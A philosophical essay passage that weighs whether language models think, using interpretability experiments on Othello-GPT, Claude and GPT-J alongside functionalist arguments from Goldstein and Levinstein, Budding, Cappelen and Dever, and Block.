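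Othello-GPT is deep enough in this sense, because its early rules help to determine who owns each disc and its later rules use that information to find legal moves. The arithmetic heuristics are harder to classify. Nikankin and colleagues distinguish direct heuristics, which favour particular answers, from indirect ones, which respond to one of the numbers in the problem and often produce features that later layers use. Later steps therefore build on the indirect heuristics, but perhaps only for a step or two.

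The number of purposes a state serves also matters. If a system used one set of rules to find legal moves and an unrelated set to count discs, it would have no single state representing the board, even if each set worked in several steps. To test for a shared state, researchers could train Othello-GPT to report which player has more discs as well as to predict moves, and then change the owner of one disc in its activations. If the same edit changed both the moves it predicted and, in a close game, the leader it reported, the network would be using one representation of the board for both tasks.

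## Whether these intermediate states amount to thought

Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas and used that result to name Austin. A functionalist who wants to conclude that such a model thinks needs a longer argument:

1. Anything that thinks has internal states that carry content and combine to produce what it does.
2. Some transformers have such states while they do some tasks.
3. Those states play roles enough like the roles of belief, desire and inference.
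4. Anything with states that play those roles thinks.
5. Therefore, some transformers think while they do some tasks.

The first premise gives only a necessary condition for thought, so the conclusion depends on the third and fourth premises. The second premise matters because, if it were false, the states described in the third would not exist.

Every premise has opponents. Pelczar rejects the first because he thinks a brain's inputs and outputs determine what it believes. People who suspect models mostly recall their training text reject the second. Some philosophers accept the second but think nobody has established the third. Block rejects the fourth.

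### Whether the states represent anything

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein defend the second premise and leave the third open. They collect five conditions from rival theories of representation. To count as a representation, an internal state should carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and have gained its function through some process of selection.

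Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five. For the first two they rely mainly on Othello-GPT. For structure, they cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1 and asked which direction the 1 was in. After seeing only northerly and easterly examples, the model could also name southerly and westerly positions. The process of selection is training, which keeps the weights that reduce errors. Training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutations are random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters.

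Their evidence that models reason in familiar ways is weaker. One experiment they cite, by Musker and Pavlick, used a story in which someone ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up water, and another person later uses it on a spill. GPT-4's judgments about whether such an object was a mop were much like people's. Changing the object's shape or how the second person used it affected the judgments more than changing why the first person made it. But the experimenters looked only at GPT-4's answers, and a complete lookup table would have given the same ones.

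Yetman also concludes that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models, and is careful about what counts as one. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available where it was printed. A person who finds her way with the map uses only the information about streets, so for her the map represents streets and not ink. If she used it to soak up spilled milk, she wouldn't be using its information at all. Yetman wants such a standard because machine-learning researchers often call any state between a network's input and output a representation.

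Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations are thoughts or beliefs. A typical representation in this sense is something like the grammatical analysis of a sentence that a listener's brain produces without her noticing. Human brains contain many such states, and few people would count them as thoughts, so the second premise could be true while the third is false.

The second premise might also be true of only a few tasks. The sceptic in Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, who thinks models do well only on cases close to their training examples, can accept the Dallas experiment and still doubt that it is typical.

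### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies to describe a kind of knowledge that a network could have even if none of its states were beliefs. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and retrieves it when needed. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to fit. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs might conform to both a rule about pointed ears and one about slit pupils, because the animals in its pictures fit both.

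Tacit knowledge lies between these. A single mechanism inside the system, which Davies calls a causal common factor, explains its behaviour in all the cases the rule covers, but the system doesn't store the rule in a form that anyone could read off. Suppose a network completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If it has tacit knowledge of where the tower is, changing one mechanism will change all these answers, but if it has memorised each sentence separately, changing one entry will leave the others as they were.

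Davies thought neural networks could not meet his conditions. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases may share no property that would trigger the same mechanism. Budding replies that the representations only need to be similar enough for the network to process them in the same way.

The main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model. After they edited the model to locate the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, its output also placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts alone. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Hase and colleagues found that editing other places in the model worked about as well. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model normally stores the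 fact.

Budding leaves aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. Tacit knowledge is certainly not enough for thought, because a causal common factor doesn't have to combine with anything. The imaginary translator that matched new words to stored groups of letters had a common factor for each group, but it only looked up answers.

Tacit knowledge also tends to have a narrow use. A speaker may rely on a rule of grammar whenever she forms a sentence and be unable to use it for anything else. But her belief that the shop shuts at six may make her hurry, ring a friend who lives nearby or change her dinner plans. The edited fact about the Eiffel Tower is a little more like a belief than a rule of grammar, since it affected the model's walking directions as well as its statements about where the tower is.

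### Whether inspecting a mechanism can reveal a thought

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) accept that language models think, but they don't believe we should reach this conclusion by looking inside the models. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They infer that it also has beliefs, desires and intentions, because things that answer questions well usually know something and things that act usually have aims.

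They say that they are not functionalists. They treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in, so they can admit that Blockhead is possible without giving up their conclusion. Similarly, if we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be in the same position. A sceptic has to name a feature, argue that nothing can think without it, and show that language models lack it.

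This is a fair demand, and functionalists have tried to meet it for the lookup table. Cappelen and Dever are too confident, however, when they say that we almost never mistake a mindless thing for one with a mind. Block reports that ELIZA was remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations. Someone who knows that a system learned from an enormous amount of human writing also has another possible explanation for why it sounds like a person.

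Cappelen and Dever argue that the states researchers detect in a network are neither sufficient nor necessary for mental states. To show that the detected states aren't sufficient, they imagine researchers studying a network that identifies animals. The researchers work out which image most strongly activates one part of the network, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only a pattern of pixels that the researchers themselves called a snout. Similarly, if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, this wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

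A functionalist can agree about both examples, because neither involves changing a state to see what it does. If the pattern of neurons represented Argentina, replacing it with a pattern for Chile should change what you say about capitals and neighbouring countries, but it presumably wouldn't. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's internal state for Texas with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This effect is evidence that the original internal state stood for Texas, and the evidence doesn't depend on what anyone called it.

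The reply assumes that a state can get its content from its causal role, which no experiment on a network can prove. But Cappelen and Dever allow that such experiments might support conclusions about thought when combined with further philosophical argument, and functionalism, if true, supplies that argument.

Cappelen and Dever argue that these intermediate states aren't necessary for reasoning. They begin with a speaker whose brain contains a module that applies the rules of grammar. She rarely uses it when she talks. She usually takes a sentence she remembers and swaps a few words, and the module checks and corrects these shortcuts when her brain is less busy. Cappelen and Dever say that she is following the rules of grammar whenever she speaks, even when someone examining her brain would find only shortcuts. The module could even be outside her head, such as a linguist who corrects her.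 A model might likewise be reasoning when it infers "if A, then D" from "if A, then B", "if B, then C" and "if C, then D", even if researchers find no separate steps inside it.

The example is more convincing for grammar than for inference. Someone can follow a rule of grammar because she corrects her speech to fit it, but inferring requires one thought to lead to another. If logicians checked every entry in a lookup table and rewrote any that broke the laws of logic, their corrections would make the table conform to those laws, but it would still produce each answer in a single step. Cappelen and Dever themselves accept that someone can answer correctly from memory without reasoning. If correction were enough for reasoning, anyone who had memorised checked answers would be reasoning whenever she recited them.

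They are right that failing to find intermediate steps is weak evidence that none exist, since the methods miss so much. But a functionalist can still specify what to look for. In one of their examples, exactly two of the four runners in a race tie. Six different pairs could tie, and for each pair there are six possible finishing orders, so the race has 36 possible outcomes. Claude can answer "36" without writing out any steps. If it first computed the number of pairs and then multiplied by six, changing the internal state that represents the number of pairs from 6 to 5 should make it answer "30".

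### A calculator and a simulated body

A pocket calculator passes this sort of test, though hardly anyone believes that it thinks. When someone types 7 × 6 and then + 5, the calculator holds 42 before it displays 47. Changing the stored 42 to 40 would make it display 45. The same change would give 35 if the next operation were − 5, and 20 if it were ÷ 2. The stored number carries content in the same sense as the adding program's s, and it combines with whatever operation comes next.

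This limits what we can conclude from the best experiments on language models. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China, Claude gave the right new answer about the capital, the language and the continent. The calculator's 40 likewise gives the right new answer for addition, subtraction and division.

Claude differs from the calculator in important ways. Its states concern countries, animals and rhymes as well as numbers. It also finds the state before the capital without being told to, whereas the calculator's user chooses every step. But a satellite navigation device also chooses its own intermediate steps when it plans a route, and it isn't obvious that the device thinks.

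Functionalists can explain that the calculator doesn't think because it lacks the rest of the network of states that commonsense psychology describes. It has no desire to help with someone's accounts that leads it to display 47, and nothing could make it suspect that it had misread a key. Its states don't satisfy the third premise, so it doesn't count against the fourth. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representation comes in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some extent. If thought also comes in degrees, the calculator has so little of it that ordinary people are right to ignore it.

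Block's example of a computer that simulates every particle in your body tests the fourth premise. The computer starts with each particle's position, velocity and charge, calculates how light from a screen would affect them, and makes a robot type whatever your fingers would have typed.

Unlike the calculator, this machine seems to have states with the right roles. If your belief that it is raining consists in a pattern of activity among your nerve cells, the machine contains numbers that describe the particles in that pattern. Someone could change those numbers without changing the ones that describe your desire to stay dry, and the robot would then leave its umbrella at home. So if Block is right that the machine has no intelligence, the fourth premise is false.

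Block admits that his verdict needs some discussion. He reasons that the machine is calculating the paths of particles and not doing philosophy, but it might be doing both. Cappelen and Dever warn against a similar inference about language models, pointing out that Michael Jordan can be a basketball player without being just a basketball player. The machine might do philosophy by calculating the paths of particles, just as we do it by sending signals between nerve cells.

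Block could answer that the machine's numbers stand for the positions of particles, not for rain. Each number does stand for a position, but a large pattern of them might also stand for rain, as a pattern of activity in your brain does even if no single nerve cell does. He also imagines machines that simulate your nervous system or your psychology instead of your particles. If the psychology simulator had a separate state for each of your beliefs and desires, and those states affected one another as yours do, it would be hard to say why it was only a simulation. Someone who still feels sure that it wouldn't think has a reason to reject functionalism, but the particle simulator is a much less clear case of a machine that doesn't think than the lookup table is.

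The complaint that a language model only predicts the next token has the same weakness as Block's reason. A model may predict "Austin" by first computing which state Dallas is in. Goldstein and Levinstein make this reply to Bender and colleagues, who call language models "stochastic parrots", by arguing that a system trained to predict the words of a physics textbook would do better if it represented some physics.

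### Links to the world, desires and changing beliefs

A text-only model has never seen a cat. Bender and Koller compare such a model to an octopus that listens in on messages two people on different islands send each other by undersea cable. The octopus learns to imitate one of them, but when the other describes a catapult she has just invented, the octopus has only her words to go on. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about whether the octopus could represent the catapult. They point out that cats cause the text about cats that models learn from, so models are causally connected to cats, though indirectly.

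They also think a system might form hypotheses about whatever produced its text. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on symbols produced by a process whose states the networks never saw. The researchers found estimates in the networks' activations of how likely each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. A model might learn about the world from text in a similar way, although the world is far more complicated than the processes in that experiment.

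Many models now also receive pictures, and some control robots. PaLM-E, a Google system, can find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up with a robotic arm. Such a system more clearly meets Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's condition that inputs and outputs connect a thinker naturally with its surroundings. But a robot controlled by a lookup table could also have cameras and arms, so meeting this condition does not remove the need for internal states that combine.

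Desires are a bigger problem. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. A language model's behaviour often changes when a request is slightly reworded, which makes it hard to say what the model is trying to bring about. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires.

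They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess while another wants to write a poem. Or every conversation might serve a single lasting aim, such as pleasing the user. Almost anything a model writes could be an attempt to please, so the second reply can't be tested unless someone can say which outputs would count against it. The first is more plausible, though it implies that each agent exists only as long as its conversation.

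Models that write software provide better evidence of desires. They divide a job into parts, run tests and change their plans when the tests fail. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs about the program and a desire to do what the user asked. They also give reasons for doubt: the user sets the goal, the agent keeps nothing from one session to the next, and its behaviour may come from a patchwork of tendencies produced by its training and instructions.

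The first of these reasons is weak, because an employee who does what her manager asks usually wants to do it, at least while she is at work. The patchwork is more troubling, because if separate tendencies produce the agent's separate actions, the agent may have no single state that interacts with its beliefs as a desire would. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it has such a state.

Grace Helton argues that you have a belief only if you ought to give it up when you meet strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do so only if you can. A language model's weights stay the same during a conversation, so it may seem unable to revise its beliefs, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations do change. Models often answer better when the prompt includes examples, such as Einstein's and Gandhi's nationalities before a question about Marie Curie's. Goldstein and Levinstein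 conclude that a model might have beliefs that come and go with its activations, even if what its weights store is too fixed to count as belief.

Their reply is reasonable, since a person who forgot every conversation could still change her mind during one. But some states don't last through a conversation when we would expect them to. In the guessing game with the fast version of Gemini 3, no number was consistent with all of the model's answers, so it can't have kept the same number from turn to turn.

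### How far the evidence reaches

A transformer easily meets the weakest of the four demands on a thinker, which is to have some intermediate states, but so does a memory chip. The strictest demand is to process information as people do, and models probably fail it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit instead of carrying. Failing this demand is no reason to deny that the model thinks, because intelligent Martians would fail it too.

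The demand for contentful states that combine is the highest that the experiments clearly show any transformer to meet, and they show it only for certain tasks:

| Task | What the interventions found | Contentful states that combine? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions, in several Claude models | Changing the unstated answer often changes the final one to match, depending on what the question asks | Yes for some kinds of fact, especially about countries |
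| Finding a rhyme, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | A word chosen in advance affects the words leading up to it | Yes, in some poems |
| Legal moves in Othello, in a network trained on random games | Changing who owns a disc changes the predicted moves to match | Yes |
| Arithmetic, in four general language models | Many narrow rules jointly favour the right answer | Borderline, because few rules seem to build on the results of others |
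| Continuing a Spanish passage, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Changing "Spanish" to "French" has almost no effect | Not shown |

The third premise depends on the remaining demand, for states with the roles of belief and desire. The Texas state has part of the role of a belief, because the question about Dallas led to it, it combined with a state for what the question asked, and it helped produce the answer. But a model could represent Texas without believing that Dallas is in Texas. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that a believer might also have to distinguish internally between claims it takes to be true and claims it takes to be false, and use this distinction when deciding what to write. Some researchers report finding such a distinction in language models, but others, including Levinstein, think their studies are flawed.

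Of these intermediate states, the planned rhymes in Claude's poems come closest to a desire. When Lindsey and colleagues activated a planned word such as "rabbit", Claude usually ended the line with it, but worded the rest of the line differently in each poem. Pursuing the same end by different means is part of how a desire or an intention works, though this plan lasted for only one line.

Researchers could test for the fuller roles by checking whether a software-writing agent's states work together as Anna's belief and desire did when she reached for the ice cream. Suppose the agent is trying to make a program faster, and researchers find one state for this aim and another for which file contains the slow code. Changing the second state should send the agent to a different file. Changing the aim from saving time to saving memory should make the agent use what it knows about the same files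 differently.
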